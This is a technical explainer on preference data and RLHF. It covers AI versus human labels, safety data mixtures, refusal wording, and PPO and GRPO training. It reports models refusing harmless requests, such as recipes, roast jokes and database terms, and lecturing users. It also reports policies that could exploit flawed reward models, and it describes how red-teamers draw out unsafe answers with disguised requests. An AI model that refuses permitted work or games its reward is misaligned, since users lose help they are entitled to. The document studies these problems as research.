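The larger models did better with these weighted labels than with human labels. Even training on only the 30% of pairs the small model was most confident about beat training on all the human labels. But the researchers measured success by how often a reward model scored the new answers above the SFT model's, and they ran each experiment once. A reward model may score a policy's answers higher after training on clear, consistent pairs even if people would not notice the difference.

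This approach gives the least weight to uncertain pairs, while Xu and colleagues send many of them to people. Both improved on noisy human labels, so some of the benefit probably comes from reducing the influence of unreliable pairs. This may also hide real differences in taste.

### The case for keeping human labels

Human labels can be used to measure how an AI judge differs from people. *ABC-Align* (2026) argues that AI labels contain systematic errors, which do not average out as more labels are collected.

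Adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels does little to correct the AI judge's bias. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, but an AI judge prefers it only 40% of the time. A mixture of 1,000 human labels and 99,000 AI labels would favour the shorter answer 40.2% of the time. If the judge also labels the 1,000 pairs that people labelled, the developer can measure the 20-point gap and correct for it, on average, across all the AI labels.

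Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to DPO. They start with the average loss on the AI-labelled pairs, $L_{\text{AI}}$, and subtract an estimate of its bias:

$$L = L_{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

The sum covers the $n$ pairs that have both labels, and $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$. The bracket is zero when the labels agree. The weight $w_i$ corrects for differences between the models that wrote the two sets of answers by giving more influence to human-labelled answers that resemble the AI-labelled ones.

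In tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, this method outperformed simple mixing and did almost as well as training on clean labels for every pair. Some of those clean labels came from models because human labels were unavailable. The accuracy of the correction also depends on the human sample. With 1,000 labels, the 20-point estimate in the example would typically be off by one or two points, and if the labellers themselves favour long answers, the method will reproduce that bias.

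Song adds that people often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks to set a reliable standard. Better tools can help with those tasks, and a program can check the answers to many of them. Questions of taste have no such check, and an AI label on them records only the labelling model's preference.

The need for human labels may also grow as models improve. *ABC-Align* cites a 2025 proof that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels required by more than half, however many AI labels the developer adds. A developer training a small model can use a stronger model as the judge, but no stronger model is available to the developer of the strongest one.

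## Adversarial prompts and the share of safety data

In ordinary labelling, a person asks the model for something useful and picks the better answer. In adversarial labelling, or red-teaming, the person tries to get an unsafe answer from the model and then judges the results. Developers collect adversarial comparisons separately because few everyday requests are dangerous, so ordinary comparisons contain few examples of how a model should answer dangerous ones.

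### How labellers draw out unsafe answers

Anthropic and Meta gave their labellers opposite instructions. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two answers at each turn of a red-team conversation, then reversed the choices for training so that the less harmful answer was treated as the preferred one. Touvron and colleagues report that Meta's labellers wrote prompts they expected to cause unsafe behaviour, then picked the safest answer under written guidelines.

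For a single pair of answers, both instructions produce the same label. The choice between them matters more in a long conversation, because the conversation continues from the answer the labeller picked. Anthropic's instruction made each turn build on the worse answer, which helped crowdworkers push the model towards serious failures. But it left few examples of a model steering such a conversation in a better direction. Bai and colleagues saw this as a weakness, because a model could score well on red-team prompts by declining to answer.

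Anthropic also released 38,961 red-team dialogues, which Ganguli and colleagues describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Each includes the attacker's rating of how successful the attack was. The dialogues are useful for studying attacks, but they do not add to the count of preference pairs because they are whole conversations with no rejected alternatives.

Meta's guidelines covered three broad areas of risk: criminal activity, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine, finance and law. Labellers also varied the style of their questions, because a model may decline a plain request but answer a disguised version of it. Under the guidelines, a good answer dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and, where possible, gave further information, rather than only refusing.

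Meta also ran red-team exercises with more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, and used the resulting conversations in training. Over several rounds, the number of successful attacks each person could write per hour against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 1.8 to 0.45. This rate depends on the attackers' skill, so it does not measure how well the model would resist people with new methods.

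### What the safety comparisons contain

Meta counted 43,966 harmlessness comparisons and 122,387 helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's public data, so 26% of the comparisons concern harmlessness. Answers in the harmlessness comparisons average 46 tokens, against 88 in the helpfulness comparisons, so they make up only about 16% of the judged text.

Meta also recorded whether each answer in its own safety comparisons was safe. The table shows these results alongside the accuracy of Meta's safety reward model on each kind of pair, where guessing would score 50%.

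| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Share of safety comparisons | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

Fewer than one pair in five contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one, and the reward model was reliable only on those pairs. In more than a third, the labeller could only pick the less bad of two unsafe answers. A large set of safety comparisons can therefore contain far fewer that clearly show the line between safe and unsafe answers. Meta left out any pair in which the labeller preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, assuming that people would also find the safer answer better.

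Meta trained its safety reward model on all of its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mix. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, probably because safety alone gives little reason to prefer either one. Meta also added a loss term that trained the model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, which raised the share of unsafe answers it detected from 73.0% to 90.4%. During PPO, Meta combined the scores from its safety and helpfulness reward models.

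### How general preferences can weaken safety

A model that behaves safely after supervised fine-tuning can become much less safe if its preference data come from people with priorities other than safety. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison of 14 datasets, DPO on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and DPO on votes from 2024 lowered it to 58.1. PPO with a reward model trained on the 2023 votes lowered it only to 79.4.

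The voters may have preferred toxic answers, as Ivison and colleagues suggest, but their way of measuring safety allows another explanation. Their score averages two tests, of which ToxiGen checks whether a model writes toxic text about particular groups when a prompt invites it. The other, XSTest, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. Its score combines recall $R$, the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses, with precision $P$, the share of its refusals that are justified:

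$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A model that never refused anything would score 0 on XSTest. If it also wrote nothing toxic, its average would be 50, not far below the 58.1 that Ivison and colleagues measured. Much of the drop could therefore have occurred because the model nearly stopped refusing. People who vote on answers to their own questions have a reason to vote against refusals. The averages alone don't show how much of the drop came from fewer refusals and how much from more toxic language.

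### Llama 2's test of adding safety data

Touvron and colleagues tested how the amount of safety data affects a model. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. Safety data therefore made up at most about 10% of the mixture.

The safety reward model's average score rose substantially as the safety data increased, and the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed the same. Touvron and colleagues think this is because the model already had enough helpfulness data. A developer with much less helpfulness data might see a different result.

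Touvron and colleagues describe the test as varying the data in the RLHF stage, but they trained each version from the pretrained Llama 2 model for two passes over the data, using their supervised fine-tuning recipe. The test therefore does not measure what happens when a developer adds safety comparisons to a reward model's training set or adversarial prompts to PPO. In a separate comparison of two intermediate chat models, the one whose RLHF stage included adversarial prompts scored higher on safety, with no clear loss of helpfulness.

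Meta scored both tests with its own reward models, and a safety reward model can give a high score to a useless answer. One prompt was a question about the taste of a dessert with a suggestive name. The version trained without safety data wrongly described a savoury dish, and scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The version trained on all the safety data answered as if the question were about sex, lecturing the user on consent, and scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. This mistake would therefore appear as an improvement in the average safety score.

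In another example, the model gradually became more cautious as the share of safety data rose. A user preparing for a comedy roast asked for cutting jokes. With 10% of the safety data, the model wrote them and added a reminder not to hurt anyone. With 25%, it first refused but then offered gentle jokes, and with 50% it gave only advice about being respectful. People could reasonably disagree about which answer is best.

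### False refusals

Meta saw the model becoming more cautious in conversation and measured how often it refused harmless requests because of irrelevant safety concerns. Meta used a classifier to detect these refusals on the ordinary helpfulness tests and on 210 borderline prompts it had written to look unsafe. One was a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

| Prompts | Lowest false refusal rate | Rate with all the safety data |
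|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpfulness tests | 0.006% (1 refusal) | About 0.05% (8 refusals) |
| 210 borderline prompts | 15% (about 32 refusals) | 27% (about 57 refusals) |

The refusal rates on ordinary and borderline prompts both rose with the amount of safety data. The counts for ordinary prompts imply a test set of roughly 16,000 prompts, so eight refusals could hardly affect the average helpfulness score. Refusals were concentrated among the borderline prompts, which contain words that often appear in dangerous requests. Even the lowest refusal rate on these prompts was 15%, which suggests that the model had learned some of its caution from other data.

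Neither rate measures how often a real user would get a false refusal, since that depends on how many of the user's prompts look unsafe. If 1% of them did, a 27% refusal rate on those would affect about one in 370 of all the user's prompts. A nurse or a security researcher might get false refusals far more often.

### Balancing adversarial and borderline prompts

Meta's training data for Llama 3 included borderline prompts, which resemble adversarial prompts but are harmless, paired with helpful answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports both the violation rate, which is how often the model breaks a safety policy, and the false refusal rate. The violation rate means little on its own, because a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero.

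Meta used both adversarial and borderline prompts in supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with a higher ratio of borderline examples in the more difficult areas of risk. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that models with 8 billion parameters needed a larger proportion of safety data than those with 70 billion to become comparably safe. Smaller models were also harder to balance, because they were worse at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. A developer training a smaller model therefore cannot copy the mixture used for a larger one, and Meta did not publish the proportions.

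Meta found that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity. Its vendors' data contained errors and inconsistencies, particularly where the safety policy was subtle, so Meta built AI tools to help check the labels. Safety training in English did not transfer readily to other languages, so Meta had to collect data for each one. It kept adding adversarial and borderline examples while tracking the rates of unsafe responses and false refusals.

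More recent work supports using harmless prompts that closely match the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted from harmful training prompts the words and phrases that models had learned to associate with refusal. Some of these, such as "inject" and "drop", are ordinary terms in database work. Training on 248 harmless examples containing such triggers limited false refusals better than training on about 22,000 general instructions. Even a large amount of ordinary data may not prevent false refusals if it lacks harmless uses of the words that trigger them.

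However, different kinds of harmless examples correct different mistakes. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) turned each harmful prompt into a harmful paraphrase, which the model should refuse, and a harmless prompt on the same topic, which it should answer. It also used a separate set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The matched prompts mainly reduced false refusals on new pairs of the same kind, and the dangerous-sounding prompts reduced them on other prompts that sounded dangerous. A developer who tests only one kind could miss a problem with the other.

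Preference pairs can penalise a needless refusal directly. For NVIDIA's model of the same name, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes reward-model data with two kinds of pair:

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | Unsafe |
| Harmless | Helpful | Needless refusal |

NVIDIA generated the needless refusals with templates, took answers from five open models and filtered the results. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) also pairs helpful answers to harmless prompts with needless refusals in one version of its DPO data, which has 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless pairs. In the other version, both answers to a harmless prompt are helpful, so the model never learns from these pairs that refusing would be a mistake.

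Researchers still know little about the ideal share of safety data. The Arabic study also tried fine-tuning mixtures with between 5% and 30% refusals, but the number of examples varied too, and its records do not give the counts. In Llama 2's test, Meta added safety examples to a fixed amount of helpfulness data, so the number of safety examples and their share of the mixture rose together, and the results cannot show which mattered.

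### Replacing human harmlessness labels

Human labels for harmlessness are expensive, and training on them can make a model evasive. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced them with judgements from a language model, guided by a short list of written principles. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which often gives harmful answers to red-team prompts. The developer asks the model to criticise its answer using a principle from the list, then rewrite it. After several rounds, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

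The fine-tuned model then writes two new answers to each red-team prompt. A labelling model reads them alongside a principle and decides which is less harmful. Its probability for each option becomes the label, so a pair can record doubt as well as a choice. If the labelling model gives answer A a probability $p$ of being the less harmful one, the reward model's loss is

$$L = -\,p\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p)\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

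With $p = 0.8$, the loss is lowest when A's score is 1.39 higher than B's. If the label recorded only that A was chosen, widening the gap would always reduce the loss, even if that choice was doubtful.

Anthropic produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in this way and combined them with 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons. Harmlessness comparisons made up 57% of the mixture, more than twice their share of Anthropic's public human data. People wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. The method still relied on human judgement, since Anthropic's researchers chose the principles.

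Models trained with AI labels showed less of the evasiveness that human labels had taught, and they more often explained why they objected to a request. But too much training overoptimized them against the reward model, and they became harsh or added the same stock phrases to most of their answers.

Chalkidis describes another form of AI feedback. The developer instructs a model to follow stated objectives, then uses its answer as the chosen one and an ordinary answer as the rejected one.

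### Who writes the refusal

The source of a refusal can affect the result even when everyone agrees that the model should refuse. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making safety pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter model from Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. In both, the model produced the rejected answer after supervised fine-tuning. The chosen answer was a refusal written either by a person or by the same model with a system prompt to refuse.

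Li and colleagues used the model's own refusals instead of human-written ones, which had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned their wording a very low probability. Training towards the human-written refusals made the model refuse more often and forget some of what it had learned, while training towards its own refusals had neither effect. A plausible reason is that with human-written refusals, DPO had to change the model's general style as well as its decision to refuse. Li and colleagues give no figures for this comparison and tested only one small model, so it is closer to practical advice than to a measured result.

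Meta had used a similar technique for Llama 2. It put a safety instruction in front of adversarial prompts, collected the model's safer answers and fine-tuned the model on them without the instruction. The technique caused false refusals when used on harmless prompts, and it could make good answers vague. Meta therefore restricted it to adversarial prompts and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

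Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying where the answers came from. GPT-4o judged how often each model gave a clearly harmful answer to 100 harmful requests. The table averages the results over the six models.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average rate of harmful answers | Range |
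|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that people chose in the original dataset | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger model's | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best of six similar models' answers | Worst of the same answers | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original human-labelled pair | Original human-labelled pair | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best of 11 models' answers | Worst of the same answers | 22% | 4–39% |
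| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of its own answers | 14% | 1–29% |

Using only the model's own answers gave the best result for all six models. But the top three rows also differ from the bottom one in how the chosen answer was picked. In those three rows, the outside answer was always the chosen one, even if the model's own answer was safer. In the rows with a "best" and a "worst" answer, a reward model compared them. Among those rows, using only the model's own answers lowered the rate from 22% or 28% to 14%, a much smaller gain than the full table suggests.

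Wang and colleagues think the model can learn a shortcut when the chosen and rejected answers in a pair come from different sources. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell chosen from rejected answers nearly every time. The model could therefore reduce its loss by copying GPT-4o's style without learning what made an answer safe. Wang and colleagues could not identify which features the model used, because matching the answers' length, format or relevance made little difference or made the results worse. They also did not test for false refusals, so the safest models in the table may have been overcautious.

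This seems to conflict with Meta's finding for Llama 3 that safety pairs worked best when the two answers had very different embeddings (numerical representations of their content). The two findings may concern different kinds of contrast. A refusal and a harmful answer from one model differ in what they tell the user, while answers from two models can also differ in many aspects of style. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

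### What the refusal says

The wording of a refusal also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split safety answers into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety answers. The table shows how often two of the models answered harmless XSTest prompts and harmful prompts from another test, MaliciousInstruct.

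| Safety answers in training | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Mistral 7B, harmless | Mistral 7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the harmful act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Dropping the stock refusal greatly reduced false refusals but led to a few more harmful answers. Kim and Kim argue that repeating the same refusal phrase across many prompts leads the model to connect refusing with surface features, such as an alarming word. An explanation that names the act ties the answer more closely to what the user wants to do.

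The pattern held when Kim and Kim used larger safety datasets. Explanation-only examples also reduced false refusals when included in the prompt without any fine-tuning. The fine-tuning in these experiments was supervised, so DPO on pairs with the same wording might have a different effect.

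## How PPO trains a model on preferences

PPO improves a language model by trial and error, making answers with high reward-model scores more likely and those with low scores less likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. For a language model, each "action" is the choice of the next token.

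Training repeats the same cycle, usually hundreds of times:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Have the current policy write an answer to each prompt.
3. Score each finished answer with the reward model.
4. Subtract the KL penalty.
5. Estimate the advantage of each token, which is how much better or worse the answer turned out than a second model, the value model, had predicted.
6. Update the policy in limited steps, and update the value model too.

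### From a score to a net reward

The reward model gives one score $r$ to the whole answer. The KL penalty applies to every token, depending on how much more likely the policy was to write it than the reference model. Added up over the answer, this gives a net reward of

$$R = r(x, y) - \beta u$$

where $u$ is the answer's log-probability ratio, the logarithm of how many times as likely the policy is to write the answer as the reference model.

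The penalty can change which of two answers comes out ahead. The table compares two made-up answers to the same prompt.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Log-probability ratio to the reference model | 20 | 5 |
| Net reward with β = 0.01 | 1.30 | 1.35 |
| Net reward with β = 0.005 | 1.40 | 1.375 |

Training favours answer B when β is 0.01, although the reward model scored it lower, and answer A when β is 0.005. Touvron and colleagues set β to 0.01 for the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and to 0.005 for the larger ones.

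A log-probability ratio of 20 for an answer means that the policy is about 485 million times as likely as the reference model to write that exact answer. If the answer has 200 tokens, the ratio comes to 0.1 per token, so the policy makes each token about 11% more likely on average.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried four values of the penalty weight β on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. A separate reward model scored the results at 0.705 with no penalty, 0.720 with β at 0.05, 0.718 at 0.1 and 0.629 at 0.2. The strongest penalty therefore scored worse than no penalty. But people might have noticed unnatural wording that the separate reward model missed, so these scores are weak evidence for dropping the penalty. The best β also depends on the scale of the reward, so a value from one project may not suit another.

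### How the value model assigns credit

A net reward of 1.30 could be poor for an easy prompt and excellent for a hard one. PPO therefore compares the net reward with a prediction from the value model, which uses the prompt and the answer so far to estimate the reward still to come. With β at 0.01, if the value model predicted 1.32 for the prompt above, answer A would have an advantage of −0.02 and answer B an advantage of +0.03, so PPO would make A less likely and B more likely.

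The value model makes a new prediction after every token, which helps to locate where an answer improved or went wrong. The change at token $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens before $t$, $V$ is the value model's prediction, and $r_t$ is the reward at that token. For most tokens, $r_t$ is only the KL penalty. The last token also receives the reward model's score. Suppose a summary is going well and the prediction stands at 1.3, but the next token makes a date wrong and the prediction falls to 0.9. Ignoring the small penalty, $\delta_t$ is −0.4.

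The advantage $A_t$ combines this change with later ones:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the weight given to later changes. (The full formula also has a discount factor, which developers often set to 1 for language models.) Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which makes the advantage equal to the actual remaining reward minus the prediction. Ivison and colleagues used 0.95, so a change ten tokens later counts for 60% of its full value, and one a hundred tokens later counts for less than 1%. With this setting, training on the early part of a long answer depends heavily on accurate predictions from the value model.

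The value model learns from the same answers as the policy, by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the actual rewards. Ivison and colleagues started it as a copy of the reward model.

### The clipped update

With an advantage for every token, PPO updates the policy to increase this objective:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

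| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta$ | The policy's parameters, which training adjusts |
| $\mathbb{E}_t$ | The average over all answer tokens in the batch |
| $x$, $y_t$, $y_{<t}$ | The prompt, the token at position $t$, and the answer's earlier tokens |
| $\pi_\theta$ | The policy as it stands now |
| $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | The policy that wrote the answers, at the start of the iteration |
| $\rho_t$ | How many times as likely the token is now as it was then |
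| $A_t$ | The token's advantage |
| $\epsilon$ | The clipping limit, often 0.2 |
| clip | Replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit |

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote the answer, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If the token's advantage is positive, raising its probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.08. The minimum in the formula prevents clipping when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if a token with a negative advantage has become 1.3 times as likely, training still pushes its probability down.

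The clip lets a developer take several training steps on one batch of answers instead of sampling new ones for each step. Schulman and colleagues found that, without a limit, repeated steps on the same data often changed the policy so much that they ruined it. They tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring an untrained policy as 0 and the best result as 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon$ at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. Replacing the clip with a penalty on the size of each update gave 0.74 at best.

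The clip slows the policy's movement, but it measures change from the policy at the start of each iteration, so changes can add up. A token whose probability rose by 20% each time would go from 0.10 to 0.62 in ten iterations without crossing the limit. The clip therefore does not replace the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from ending up far from the reference model.

Clipping has no effect at the first step on a new batch, because the policy has not yet changed and every ratio is 1. Ivison and colleagues took only one step per batch by default, so clipping had no effect in that set-up. Meta took eight for Llama 2, so clipping could matter from the second step on.

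### Memory and time

PPO keeps four models in memory.

| Model | Job | Does PPO change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | No |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come | Yes |

The value model is typically about as large as the language model, according to *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If all four models have 13 billion parameters, a developer has to hold 52 billion parameters in memory to train a 13-billion-parameter policy. The developer can save memory by adding a second output to the policy that predicts the value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that developers often use such a "value head".

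Generating the answers takes up most of PPO's training time, because a language model produces them one token at a time. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, it took more than 95% of the training time. PPO on UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 prompts took three days on 256 Google TPU chips, and training the reward model took about ten hours. DPO took nine hours on the same data.

Ivison and colleagues tried to speed up PPO by having the policy answer 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, while still updating it on 64 answers at a time. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, but the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. By the last updates on each batch, the policy was no longer the version that had written the answers. Generating four answers per prompt, with 256 prompts at a time, recovered half of the drop in score, but training took 32 hours.

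When Meta trained Llama 2 with PPO, it split the model's parameters across many GPUs. This worked well for updating the model but made generating answers about 20 times slower. Meta fixed most of the slowdown by assembling the full model on each machine before generation.

### Where the human comparisons enter

Preference pairs affect PPO only through the reward model. Once that model is trained, PPO no longer uses the chosen and rejected answers and needs only prompts, which do not have to be labelled.

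A developer can use PPO to improve a particular skill without collecting new comparisons. Ivison and colleagues ran it on prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, their best PPO-trained model solved 62% of the test problems, up from 46% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

This works only if the reward model can judge answers to the new prompts. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, mathematics prompts gave worse results on the same benchmark than UltraFeedback's own prompts. Ivison and colleagues found that even with the 70-billion-parameter reward model, adding mathematics and coding prompts to the mixture lowered the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 65.8 to 58.9.

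### Llama 2: rejection sampling first, then PPO

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2's chat model on preferences. For the first four, it used only rejection sampling, which is simpler than PPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the chosen answers as if humans had written them. For the fifth version, Meta applied PPO to a model already trained with rejection sampling.

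Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt from a fixed model, while PPO, as Meta used it, draws one answer per prompt from a policy that keeps changing. Touvron and colleagues note that this difference shrank in practice because they repeated rejection sampling with each new version of the model.

Meta did rejection sampling only with its 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on that model's best answers. The third version was trained only on answers from the second and became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta largely solved this by adding the best answers from earlier versions back into the training data.

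For PPO, Meta had to turn the scores of its safety and helpfulness reward models, $R_s$ and $R_h$, into a single reward:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an answer to an ordinary prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.10 if its safety score is 0.10, but 0.9 if its safety score is 0.20. For a risky prompt, helpfulness does not affect the reward, so a safe but useless answer can receive a high reward.

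On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. An unsafe answer that scored higher would be judged on helpfulness alone unless Meta had tagged the prompt, so the rule relied heavily on good tagging.

Meta then converted the scores from a 0-to-1 scale to an unbounded one, standardised them, and finally subtracted the KL penalty. Touvron and colleagues found that standardising made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the penalty.

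Each iteration used a batch of 512 answers, split into eight groups of 64 with one training step per group. Training ran for 200 to 400 iterations, and Meta used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. The policy therefore learned from about 100,000 to 200,000 of its own answers, while the reward models had learned from well over a million comparisons. For the 70-billion-parameter model, each iteration took about 330 seconds, so the full run took between 18 and 37 hours.

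### Three changes that made PPO work better

PPO has many settings, and poor choices can leave a model worse than it was before. Xu and colleagues started with a basic version that used batches of 64 and added three changes, one at a time:

- **Advantage normalisation** rescales the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the size of the updates depends less on the scale of the rewards.
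- **Larger batches** average over more answers, which makes each update less noisy. The default in their other experiments was 512.
- **A slowly updated reference model** follows the policy as a moving average of its parameters, instead of staying frozen.

They tested the changes on dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and on programming problems with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. The dialogue column shows the score from a separate reward model. The APPS columns show the share of problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContests column shows the share solved within 1,000 attempts.

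| Training | Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On introductory programming problems, basic PPO scored less than half as high as the SFT model, but PPO with all three changes scored higher than the SFT model. On dialogue, basic PPO achieved most of the improvement, and the changes added only 0.012.

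Dialogue was also the only one of these tasks with a reward learned from human preferences. For code, the policy earned 10 points if its program passed every test and none otherwise. A moving reference model may help less when the reward is less reliable. It lets the policy move further from where it started, which is useful when a program checks the answers but could give the policy more room to exploit a flawed reward model.

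Ivison and colleagues lost a little quality with batches of 512, which seems to contradict the batch-size result, but the difference may come from how each team split its batches. Ivison and colleagues updated the policy on 64 answers at a time, while Xu and colleagues split their default batch of 512 into four groups of 128. Using more answers per update may help, even if making many updates on answers from an older version of the policy does not.

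The two teams also disagreed about how long to train. Xu and colleagues made five passes through the prompts for dialogue and 16 for code, then kept the version of the model that did best on validation data. Ivison and colleagues found that more than one pass did not help and sometimes made training collapse.

### GRPO and other methods without a value model

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward takes the place of the value model's prediction. In its basic form, every token in answer $i$ has the same advantage:

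$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. If four answers score 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.5, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The rest of the algorithm stays largely the same. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio, its clip and a KL penalty towards the reference model.

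GRPO saves memory but needs several answers per prompt, and generating answers is already the slowest part of PPO. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. GRPO also lacks the value model's token-by-token credit assignment, so a correct step in a wrong solution gets the same negative advantage as the mistake. A version that scored each reasoning step separately did better in DeepSeek's tests.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens more often when a program marks answers right or wrong than when a reward model gives them fine-grained scores. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* adds that groups become less varied as training proceeds, and that clipping limits probability increases more for rare tokens than for common ones. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a token's probability can rise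 from 0.01 by only 0.002 per iteration before clipping takes effect, while a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1.

*DeepSeekMath* also helps explain what such methods add to rejection sampling. In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on correct answers from the current policy beat fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model, and GRPO beat both. GRPO could make bad answers less likely and scale each update according to the reward, while both kinds of fine-tuning treated all correct answers alike and ignored the wrong ones.

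Dropping the value model seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *AgentArk* (2026), which trains a single model to reproduce the abilities of a team of AI agents, compared PPO and GRPO using the same reward model for both. PPO was more accurate in six of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 percentage points, and GRPO needed much less computing.

Other methods replace the value model differently or try to improve it. *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) mentions REINFORCE++, which can use the average reward of the whole batch instead, and VRPO, which goes back to using a value model to handle unreliable rewards. VRPO's approach may matter for human preferences, where the reward model is often wrong.

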